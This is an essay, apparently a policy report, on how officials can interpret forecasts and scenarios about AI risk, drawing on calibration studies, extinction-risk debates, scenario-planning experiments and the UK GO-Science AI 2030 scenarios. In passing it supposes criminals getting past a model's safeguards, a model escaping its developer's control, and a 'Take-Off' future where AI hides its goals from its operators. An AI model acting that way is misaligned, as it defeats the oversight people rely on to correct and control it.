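Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) is the largest test of officials' judgement. It covers 63,130 judgements about world affairs made between 2015 and 2023 by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time.

Suppose an official makes 100 such judgements:

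- The 58 true statements each add (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, which makes 0.58.
- The 42 false statements each add 0.9² = 0.81, which makes 34.02.
- The total is 34.6, so the Brier score is 0.346.

That score is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, while someone who said 58% each time would score about 0.244. With a 58% hit rate, any stated probability above 66% scores worse than answering 50%. The officials knew something, since statements they rated likely were true more often than those they rated unlikely, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. Over all the questions, 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.25.

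A random subset of officials answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, so numbers were not the main source of their overconfidence. Overconfidence also occurs outside security. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that trial leaders gave their own trials an average 59.6% chance of meeting the main goal, but only 43.3% of the trials did. The leaders' Brier score was 0.25.

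Friedman also found that brief training helped. Before the survey, some officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone in them would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not get the training. A score of 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Each official took the survey once, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

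In another of Friedman's tests, half the officials estimated the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and half estimated the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100% or slightly less. Across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%, so officials tended to believe whichever statement they were given. Someone commissioning an AI forecast could easily run the same test by asking half the panel for the chance that a model will cause large-scale harm and the other half for the chance that it will not. If the average answers add up to much more than 100%, the wording of the question is inflating the estimates.

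Friedman advises officials to treat a judgement of 90% as closer to 60%, and one of 10% as closer to 40%. In the survey, statements rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. If the 10% estimate of danger in the licensing example were corrected to 32%, the expected loss would be 32 for doing nothing, 30 for licensing and 19.6 for the temporary halting power, so the halting power would be the best choice. But this correction is unsafe for rare disasters, because the share of survey statements that are true depends on which statements the researchers chose. A survey full of very rare events would have produced a different correction. A forecasting team's own record is a better guide to how its estimates should be corrected.

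### Canadian analysts who were not confident enough

Some professionals are underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports that a Canadian government unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put 94% of them on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was that their forecasts were too close to 50%. The correction that best fitted their record moved forecasts of 75% up to 90% and forecasts of 25% down to 10%. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

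Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the events had happened, but this does not explain the result. Including them as partial or unknown outcomes raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. Mandel and Irwin (2021) warn in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretation of those words.

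The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, while Friedman's officials answered survey questions. Some of the analysts' forecasts were fairly safe, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. As Mandel observed in the magazine Policy Options, it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. The analysts' organisation also held them accountable for their forecasts, whereas the officials faced no consequences for their survey answers. Friedman suggests that an organisation can curb its staff's intuitive overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

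In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) therefore worry that general warnings against overconfidence will mainly produce underconfidence, which can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an underconfident team reports a 25% chance of danger, but the events it gives a 25% chance happen 10% of the time. In the licensing example, the halting power is the best option at 25%, but doing nothing is best at 10%. An official needs to know whether a team is overconfident or underconfident before adjusting its forecasts.

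### The gap between a survey and a real decision

None of these results show how an estimate affects a real decision. Friedman describes the survey answers as first intuitions, given quickly and with little at stake. A real AI decision involves staff, lawyers, lobbyists and other departments, and group discussion can correct an individual's error or make it worse.

The experiment on readers used a fictional hostage scenario, so it can show that numbers changed what people supported, but not that the change would have led to better results. The tests of estimators used questions with correct answers but did not involve decisions. Mandel and Barnes measured the accuracy of real Canadian forecasts, but not what ministers did after reading them. No study here follows a probability from the person who produced it, through the official who used it, to the outcome, and none of the experiments was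 about AI.

### A probability and the confidence behind it

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nobody doubts the figure. A political analyst who knows nothing about an election between two candidates might also say 50%. The two probabilities are the same, but there is much more behind the first. Analytic confidence is how sound a basis the analyst has for the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that labels such as "high confidence" mix up separate things, and they propose reporting each on its own:

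- **Reliability of the evidence** is how far the estimate rests on facts about this case and not on the analyst's starting assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how much well-informed people could disagree about the estimate.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate might change with the further study that time and money allow.

Two presidential decisions illustrate the difference. In 2007 American analysts were almost certain that a site in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the other parts of the programme, so the CIA director gave President Bush the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided not to attack. In 2010 and 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anything from 60% to 95%. Obama first asked for more intelligence. He ordered the raid when there were no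 useful ways left to get more, although the evidence was still circumstantial.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions by giving 223 of them invented cases in which each feature varied at random. Officials were most inclined to wait when the analysts said that more study could change their estimate. When more study was unlikely to help, officials were more inclined to wait if the analysts disagreed with each other (5.01 out of 7) than if they mostly agreed (4.31). Waiting because analysts disagree is risky, since it does not help if it will not settle the disagreement.

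The licensing example shows why responsiveness matters. Suppose two teams report a 10% chance of danger. The first says that six months of testing might move its estimate to between 8% and 12%. Doing nothing is the best option below about 14%, so the tests could not change the decision and are not worth running. The second team says there is a 75% chance that the tests will lower its estimate to 2% and a 25% chance that they will raise it to 34%, which still averages 10%. At 34%, the official would switch to the halting power, which lowers the expected loss from 34 to 20.2. Knowing the result before deciding therefore cuts the overall expected loss from 10 to about 6.6, so the tests are worth running if their expense plus any loss from the delay is less than about 3.4 units.

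A useful report would give the probability along with the evidence for it, the range of forecasters' estimates, and what could change it. For example: "We estimate a 10% chance of large-scale harm within two years. We have laboratory tests but no data on real attacks. Our members' estimates run from 2% to 30%. Tests due in March could move our estimate above 14%." The last sentence helps an official judge whether to decide now or wait for the tests.

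### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The hardest numbers to interpret are estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of this happening by 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

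Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI extinction has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a guess does not provide one.

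They also argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that the guess is reliable. If the true chance of an event is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% is penalized only 0.0001 on the Brier score when the event doesn't happen. In their thought experiment, one forecaster is perfect and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts.

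This overstates the difficulty, because an official could ignore the overall score and look only at a forecaster's 1% forecasts. If the forecaster were well calibrated, there would be only about a 5% chance that 300 unrelated events rated at 1% would all fail to happen. An official could therefore detect a general tendency to exaggerate rare risks. A stronger objection is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to human extinction from AI, which resembles none of them.

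Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are biased upward, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress erred in the other direction, predicting slower progress than occurred. But forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how dangerous it will be.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied that the critics make unstated forecasts of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write of policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" without saying how small "negligible" is. Hickman also values changes in a forecast over time. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, when some news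 outlets were still predicting that Russia would not invade. Her example is a single favorable case, and the question was settled within weeks.

One of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows an advantage of numerical probabilities. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but who would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have caught that mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worrying".

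A weaker reply is that the essay misunderstands Bayesian reasoning, the practice of holding degrees of belief and updating them on evidence, according to the show notes for Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only to basing public policy on these particular estimates. A reader makes a stronger objection in a comment beneath their essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They owe the public the same justification that they demand from people who want restrictions.

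The dispute over the probabilities matters in only some versions of the licensing decision. The table varies only the size of the disaster. It keeps the earlier costs for harmless models and the assumptions that the halting power cuts the loss from dangerous models by 60% and licensing by 70%. For simplicity, it uses the tournament medians as if they applied to this decision, although they cover the period to 2100.

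| Loss if the models prove dangerous and the government does nothing | Best option at 0.38% (superforecasters) | Best option at 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 1,000 | Do nothing | Temporary halting power |
| 10,000 | Temporary halting power | Licensing |

At a loss of 100, the two groups' disagreement about the probability doesn't affect the choice. At the larger losses, the choice depends equally on whom the official believes and how bad the official thinks the disaster would be. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if someone treats extinction as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability will justify almost any policy. An adviser should therefore show the minister the loss figure as prominently as the probability.

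Some forecasters report a spread of possible risks instead of a single number. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for an AI catastrophe, but prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, arguing that averages mislead when uncertainty is this wide. But if the government must choose today, only the average matters, as with the 10% forecast and its error bars. The spread is more useful for deciding whether to gather more evidence first.

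Narayanan and Kapoor apply Friedman and Zeckhauser's categories to these estimates and find that the evidence behind them is thin and that reasonable people disagree widely about them. Another category is how much an estimate is likely to change with new information. Here they doubt that evidence will change forecasters' minds, and they cite the tournament's finding that few participants changed theirs. If they are right, a government that waits for better estimates before deciding may wait for years and learn little. It would do better to fund tests that can answer narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network.

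## What experiments show about reading scenarios

An official who is told there is a 10% chance of disaster still doesn't know how it would happen, so advisers often write a scenario to go with the number. The scenario helps people picture the danger and plan for it. It can also make the danger seem more likely than it is, because extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

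Suppose an adviser's scenario has eight steps:

1. An AI company automates most of its own research.
2. Its models improve much faster as a result.
3. One model becomes good enough to break into well-defended networks.
4. The company releases the model without discovering this.
5. A criminal group gets past the model's safeguards.
6. The group attacks a power company.
7. The attack causes a long blackout.
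8. The blackout spreads across several states.

A scenario might have eight steps, each 85% likely if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks them one at a time will find each easy to accept, but the chance that all eight happen is only about 27% (0.85⁸). That chance rises to 66% if each step is 95% likely and falls to 10% if each is 75% likely.

The 27% is the chance of this exact story, but other events could also cause a blackout across several states. The criminals might use another company's model, for example. If the chance of such a blackout is 20% when some part of the story doesn't happen, the total chance is about 42% (27% plus a fifth of the remaining 73%). For an official judging the danger, 27% is therefore too low an estimate and 85% is too high.

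Readers can also underestimate how likely a long scenario is. Someone might judge each of eight steps on its own, give each a 60% chance, and multiply to get less than 2%. That answer is too low if the steps tend to happen together. For example, a company whose models are improving very fast is also more likely to produce one that is good at hacking.

Two events are never more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. People often judge otherwise, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They argued that a combination of events can fit people's picture of the world better than one of the events does alone.

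Professional forecasters make the mistake too. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran in July 1982 at a forecasting congress, with 115 analysts from companies, universities and research institutes. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another rated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. A companion essay, *Burdensome Details*, reports that the second group gave higher probabilities. But a suspension of relations must be at least as likely as a suspension combined with an invasion, because it could also happen without one.

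Each analyst saw only one statement, so none of them could notice the contradiction. An official who reads a single AI scenario is in the same position. *Burdensome Details* warns that people who avoid the mistake when they see both statements side by side will not necessarily avoid it in other situations.

The conjunction fallacy appears in 80% or more of judgements about some events but is very rare for others (Costello and Watts, 2017, *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*). The longer statement may have seemed likelier to analysts because the invasion of Poland gave them a reason for the break in relations. Most AI scenarios give a reason for every step, so they may have the same effect.

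### Imagining an event and unpacking it

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 proposal that people treat the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind as a clue to an event's likelihood.

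Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. Steven Sherman and colleagues later found that trying to imagine having a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms made people think they were less likely to catch it. Officials may therefore overestimate the chance of an AI cyberattack they can picture vividly and underestimate the chance of dangers that are hard to picture.

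In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports a related problem among political experts. When experts broke broad possibilities into more detailed scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities added up to more than 100%, although only one of the possibilities could happen. Each scenario was persuasive on its own, and the experts did not lower the probabilities of the others to compensate.

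Open-minded experts were more prone than others to giving too much probability to too many scenarios, because they could see merit in more of them. Tetlock called these experts "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and the others "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes were still usually the better forecasters. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory requires, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

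Unpacking could change the licensing decision. Suppose a panel puts the chance of danger at 10%, which makes doing nothing the best option. An adviser then writes four stories, about a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a financial crash and a model that escapes its developer's control. The panel gives each story 5%. The total is 20%, and the temporary halting power becomes the best option. (If the four dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 18.5%, so overlap between the stories explains little of the rise.)

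The higher figure could be right, since the panel may have forgotten some of these dangers the first time. To find out, the official could ask the panel to unpack the safe futures in the same way. If the safe futures add up to 95%, the total is 115%, so the stories have inflated the estimates. Scaling everything back to 100% would put the chance of danger at about 17%. This correction assumes the stories inflated every estimate by the same proportion, which may not be true.

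### Whether a second scenario makes readers less sure

Planners know that a single story can mislead, so they usually write several. They expect readers who see more than one possible future to be less sure of any of them.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 psychology students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who read one.

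The researchers also asked for ranges around the forecasts, and the number and type of scenarios did affect those. Confidence in a forecast and the width of the range around it are separate measures, so an official who wants to know how a scenario has affected a panel should ask members for ranges as well as how sure they feel.

An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures such as profit margins for business problems they had chosen themselves. After working with scenarios, they were less certain and gave wider ranges. The experiment had no control group, so the effect of the scenarios can't be separated from the effect of thinking about the problem again.

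Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy might explain the result. On this account, detailed stories make extreme outcomes seem likelier, so readers widen ranges that had been too narrow, and one bias partly cancels another. The evidence for this explanation is weak. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) reported that neither they nor another team could reproduce the effect. In a later reply with the same title, Derbyshire (2023) agreed that Schoemaker's original paper had not tested the explanation directly.

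Seeing an opposite scenario can even make people's views more extreme. In two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product sales or a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although that scenario has no logical bearing on what would happen if the assumed one came true. Similarly, a minister who reads about both an AI boom and an AI disaster may imagine a worse disaster than a minister who reads only about the disaster.

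### When scenarios led to worse decisions

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested how scenarios affect both forecasts and the decisions based on them. They gave 68 business students in Turkey 20 weeks of past sales for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's sales of each product, stated how confident they were, and decided how many to make, given a factory limit of 750 units in total.

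One group saw only the sales figures. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For one phone, the best case mentioned good reviews and attractive pricing, and the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

Unknown to the students, the researchers had generated the sales figures at random around an average of 125 units a week, so the best forecast was always 125.

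| What the students saw | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (best possible: 696) |
|---|---|---|
| Past sales only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Past sales and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Past sales and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Students who read scenarios made forecast errors about 40% larger than students who did not, and their production plans led to fewer units sold. Ordinary forecasting software using only the sales figures had an average error of 10.7.

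The scenarios did not make students more cautious either. Almost everyone was overconfident, with no clear difference between the three groups. Goodwin and colleagues calculated how much variation in sales each student's stated confidence implied, and only six of the 408 estimates were too high.

The scenarios made the forecasts worse by increasing the weight students gave to the latest sales figure. People who read a sales graph already tend to give too much weight to the last point. In the phone example, the final week's sales were 99, about 23 below the average. According to the researchers' statistical model of the forecasts, a drop of that size lowered the forecast by about 24 units for students without scenarios and about 34 for students with them. The researchers infer that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest change and ignored the other one.

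News of an AI incident could have a similar effect. Officials who read a pessimistic scenario and an optimistic one the week after a major hacking attack may find only the pessimistic one believable, and the reverse may be true after a quiet year.

To check whether the poor forecasts had caused the poor decisions, Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and adjusted the orders to use the whole factory. The clear difference between the groups disappeared. Yet students who had read scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 on average on a five-point scale. Favourable feedback from people who attended a scenario workshop is therefore poor evidence that it helped them.

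The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because the sales were random, so the stories contained no useful information and the best response was to ignore them. From a real scenario about AI, officials may learn something true that they had not considered. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant stories can distort a forecast, but weak evidence of how much a well-informed story can improve one.

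### Experts choosing transport investments

The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from American transport planning. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The participants included company executives and government planners, and the agencies told them their views would inform real 30-year plans.

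Each participant judged the investments before the workshop. In the first two workshops, participants then spent the morning on one randomly assigned scenario and judged the investments again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared how each investment did in each one, and gave a final judgement.

Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. But 70% of the individual judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the confidence behind it. Some experts became surer and others less sure, and these shifts roughly cancelled out. Nobody could say whether 81% was too high, since the right answers will not be known for decades.

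Reading a single scenario shifted experts' opinions towards investments that suited it. When an investment was useful in an expert's assigned scenario, 63% of the judgements that changed became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Part of this result comes from the method, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so two equally qualified advisers could come to favour different AI policies because they had read different scenarios.

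Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their judgements less often. At the port, they changed 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% for all experts. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need a reason for doubt.

The third workshop tested whether scenarios changed how much flexibility people wanted. Twenty-seven experts recommended a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure.

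| Strategy | Share of recommendations before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (commit to specific projects) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (set money aside) | 7% | 11% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for crowding out. The experts moved the other way, towards options that would let the agency change its plans.

There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The workshops also encouraged flexibility, because organisers asked participants to look for investments that did well in most scenarios, and the questionnaire pointed out which strategies were more flexible. The 351 pairs of recommendations came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent opinions.

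After the workshop, half the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought the country's roads and ports were so poor that building could not wait. An official could reasonably think the same about AI safety testing, so choosing an inflexible option after reading several scenarios is not by itself a sign of overconfidence.

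### Scenarios compared with forecasts

In the experiments so far, researchers compared people who had read scenarios with people who had not, or compared the same people's judgements before and after reading them. But officials usually have to choose between scenarios and forecasts, or decide how to combine them.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared forecasts and scenarios directly in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants recommended a way to manage a fishery, using a computer tool that showed how different strategies would turn out. The tool presented the uncertainty as forecasts to some people and as scenarios to others. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who used scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

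*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the original research plan from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, describes an invented case in which scientists disagreed about how many fish people could catch without depleting the stock. One adaptive strategy would do well whoever was right, but participants would have to design it themselves. The researchers expected scenarios to help people invent better options. In the published results, scenarios made no clear difference to how people searched for options, but gave them an advantage when choosing among them.

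A ministry that wants new ideas for AI policy may not get them from reading scenarios alone. If the halting power is not among its options at the start, someone has to design it.

Greater attention to worst cases can also lead people to pass over the robust option. In the licensing example, a reader who thinks only about the worst future would license every release, which wastes 30 units if the models prove harmless. Only someone who considers both futures would prefer the halting power. Lempert, one of the experiment's designers, helped to develop robust decision making and had long recommended it. Because the result favours that approach, other teams have reason to repeat the experiment.

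### Asking for surprising futures

The wording of a request for scenarios also affects the answers. Agencies usually ask for "plausible" futures rather than probable ones, hoping that experts will think more widely. In a 2025 experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word has that effect. They showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind house prices and Covid deaths, then asked for a high and a low value about six months to a year ahead. Participants were randomly assigned to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

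For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 when people were asked for probable values, £91,000 for plausible values and £193,000 for surprising ones. The pattern for Covid deaths was similar, although the difference there between "probable" and "plausible" could easily have been chance.

An agency that asks for plausible AI scenarios may therefore get stories close to what its experts already expect. Asking for surprising futures is an easy way to get a broader set, which forecasters can then assess. But a wider range is not always more accurate. Derbyshire and colleagues did not test whether the surprising values were closer to what happened, and their participants were members of the public recruited online, not specialists.

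### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because participants had different tasks. Kuhn and Sniezek's students and Goodwin's students had to turn stories into a single number. They had no probabilities for weighting the stories, which made them more confident or less accurate. The transport experts and the fishery participants used scenarios to compare options. They could ask whether a port or a catch limit would still work in each future without knowing how likely that future was, and they moved towards flexible or robust choices.

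The number of scenarios matters less than planners tend to assume. Kuhn and Sniezek's students were no less confident after reading two scenarios than after reading one, and opposite scenarios made their forecasts more extreme. The transport workshops used three or four scenarios, but participants also had to present their scenario's results to each other and identify which investments did well in all of them. That discussion may have mattered more than the number of scenarios.

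The studies may disagree about confidence partly because some tested students and others tested experts. The students in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment knew little about the murder rate in 2046, so any story may have felt like useful information. The transport executives already had firm opinions. But expertise doesn't fully protect readers, since the analysts at the 1982 congress were professionals.

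The scenarios also differed in kind. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews to evaluate a method called scenario discovery. Analysts simulate a policy in a large number of possible futures and use statistical software to find the conditions in which it misses its goals. Those conditions become the scenario, which therefore describes the policy's weak points, whereas the stories that Goodwin's students read described a product's prospects.

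No experiment has varied all these features at once, so these explanations are still guesses. When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature, they found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. The third, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded. In 2023, Derbyshire and colleagues still called such experiments extremely rare. They cited an earlier count of 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone had tested.

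None of the experiments described here was about AI policy, and none tracked the actual results of a government's decision. They support the limited conclusion that scenarios are risky for estimating probabilities and more promising for comparing policies.

### How to read a scenario

Suppose the official receives the blackout scenario with a recommendation to license every release. Before reading the scenario, the official should reduce its ending to one checkable sentence, such as "an AI-assisted attack will cut power in several states before 2029", and write down how likely that event seems and which policy they prefer. Anyone who does this only after reading can't tell how much the story changed their mind.

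The official can also repeat the 1982 experiment on the advisory panel. Half the members estimate the chance of the blackout from the sentence alone, and the other half first read the full scenario. Suppose the first half say 10% and the second half say 20%. The second half should then explain which fact in the scenario raised their estimate. If they mention a recent test in which a model broke into a power company's network, the increase may be justified, and the first half should hear about it too. If they can say only that the story was convincing, the official should stay closer to 10%.

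If seven of the eight steps are 90% likely and the company's failure to notice the model's hacking skill is only 30% likely, the whole story has about a 14% chance. Better evidence about that failure would change the estimate most. The failure may also be the easiest step for a policy to prevent, for example by requiring tests before release. A scenario can help an official find such a policy even if the full story is unlikely.

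Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one to separate groups, so that neither gets ignored. In the licensing example, one team would work on the blackout and the other on a future in which the models prove harmless. Each team should score all three policies. The blackout team would rank licensing first and the other would rank doing nothing first, but both would rank the temporary halting power second. A minister who saw only their first choices would not hear about the halting power.

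## Checking published AI scenarios before using them

Officials without time to commission scenarios can start from published ones. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) describes five possible futures for AI in 2030 and gives no probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with dates for each step. Both teams have since revised their work, so officials can see which assumptions failed and how quickly.

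### How GO-Science chose its five futures

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes, such as controlled or open access, which made 32 combinations. The team checked the outcomes against each other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

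None of these steps measured likelihood. "Plausible" meant that experts generally felt a scenario could happen. The vote was for a diverse and interesting set, so a less interesting scenario could be left out even if it was more likely than any of those chosen.

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| 2023 uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
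|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the five scenarios has a cooperation score above 3. None combines very capable AI, weak safety and heavy use, although that combination could do great damage. A department that tested its plans against all five would still not have tested them against that combination.

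GO-Science also left out largely benign futures to test policies against difficulties. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. This may be partly because the futures researchers showed them were full of problems.

### What events overtook

GO-Science did not publish the 2023 scenarios until April 2025, and it released a new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. The new edition has six uncertainties, because it separates how widely people use AI from how many jobs AI replaces. Four of its five scenarios are reworked versions of earlier ones.

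| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Progress has slowed and AI adds little to growth |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Progress has slowed, but cheap open models spread widely and help attackers |
| Augmented Growth | None | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI is just as capable, but many people lose their jobs and profits go abroad |
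| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI outperforms experts and hides its goals from the people who run it |

Augmented Growth adds the kind of benign future that was missing. Take-Off adds the dangerous combination, with scores of 5 for capability, 1 for security and 4 for adoption.

The slowest scenarios in the 2023 set became outdated first. The set's lowest capability outcome was a "call and response" system under human oversight. In AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks, and only organisations that had solved the practical problems used partly autonomous agents. But by June 2026, GO-Science judged that AI already worked with high autonomy and beat experts in some fields. In the new edition's slowest scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

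The scoring scale therefore also changed. AI "Wild West" had a capability score of 3, while Open Frontier has a score of 1, although the AI systems in Open Frontier are far more capable. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that GO-Science now expected AI to be less capable.

Slow Burn, the new slow end of the range, already looks less plausible. It describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. Three months after publication, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That result can still fit Slow Burn, which allows AI to beat experts at tasks with easily checked answers, because a computer can check a proof. But a department that uses Slow Burn as its cautious case should ask whether AI in 2030 could still be that limited.

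The 2023 edition also listed "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario, which readers can now check.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, and China came to lead in open-weight models |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new model architecture calms fears that scaling has reached its limit | Reasoning models brought large gains, mainly through new training methods |
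| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push developers towards narrow AI | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and general-purpose agents spread |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A conflict cuts the supply of advanced chips | No conflict did so in 2025 |

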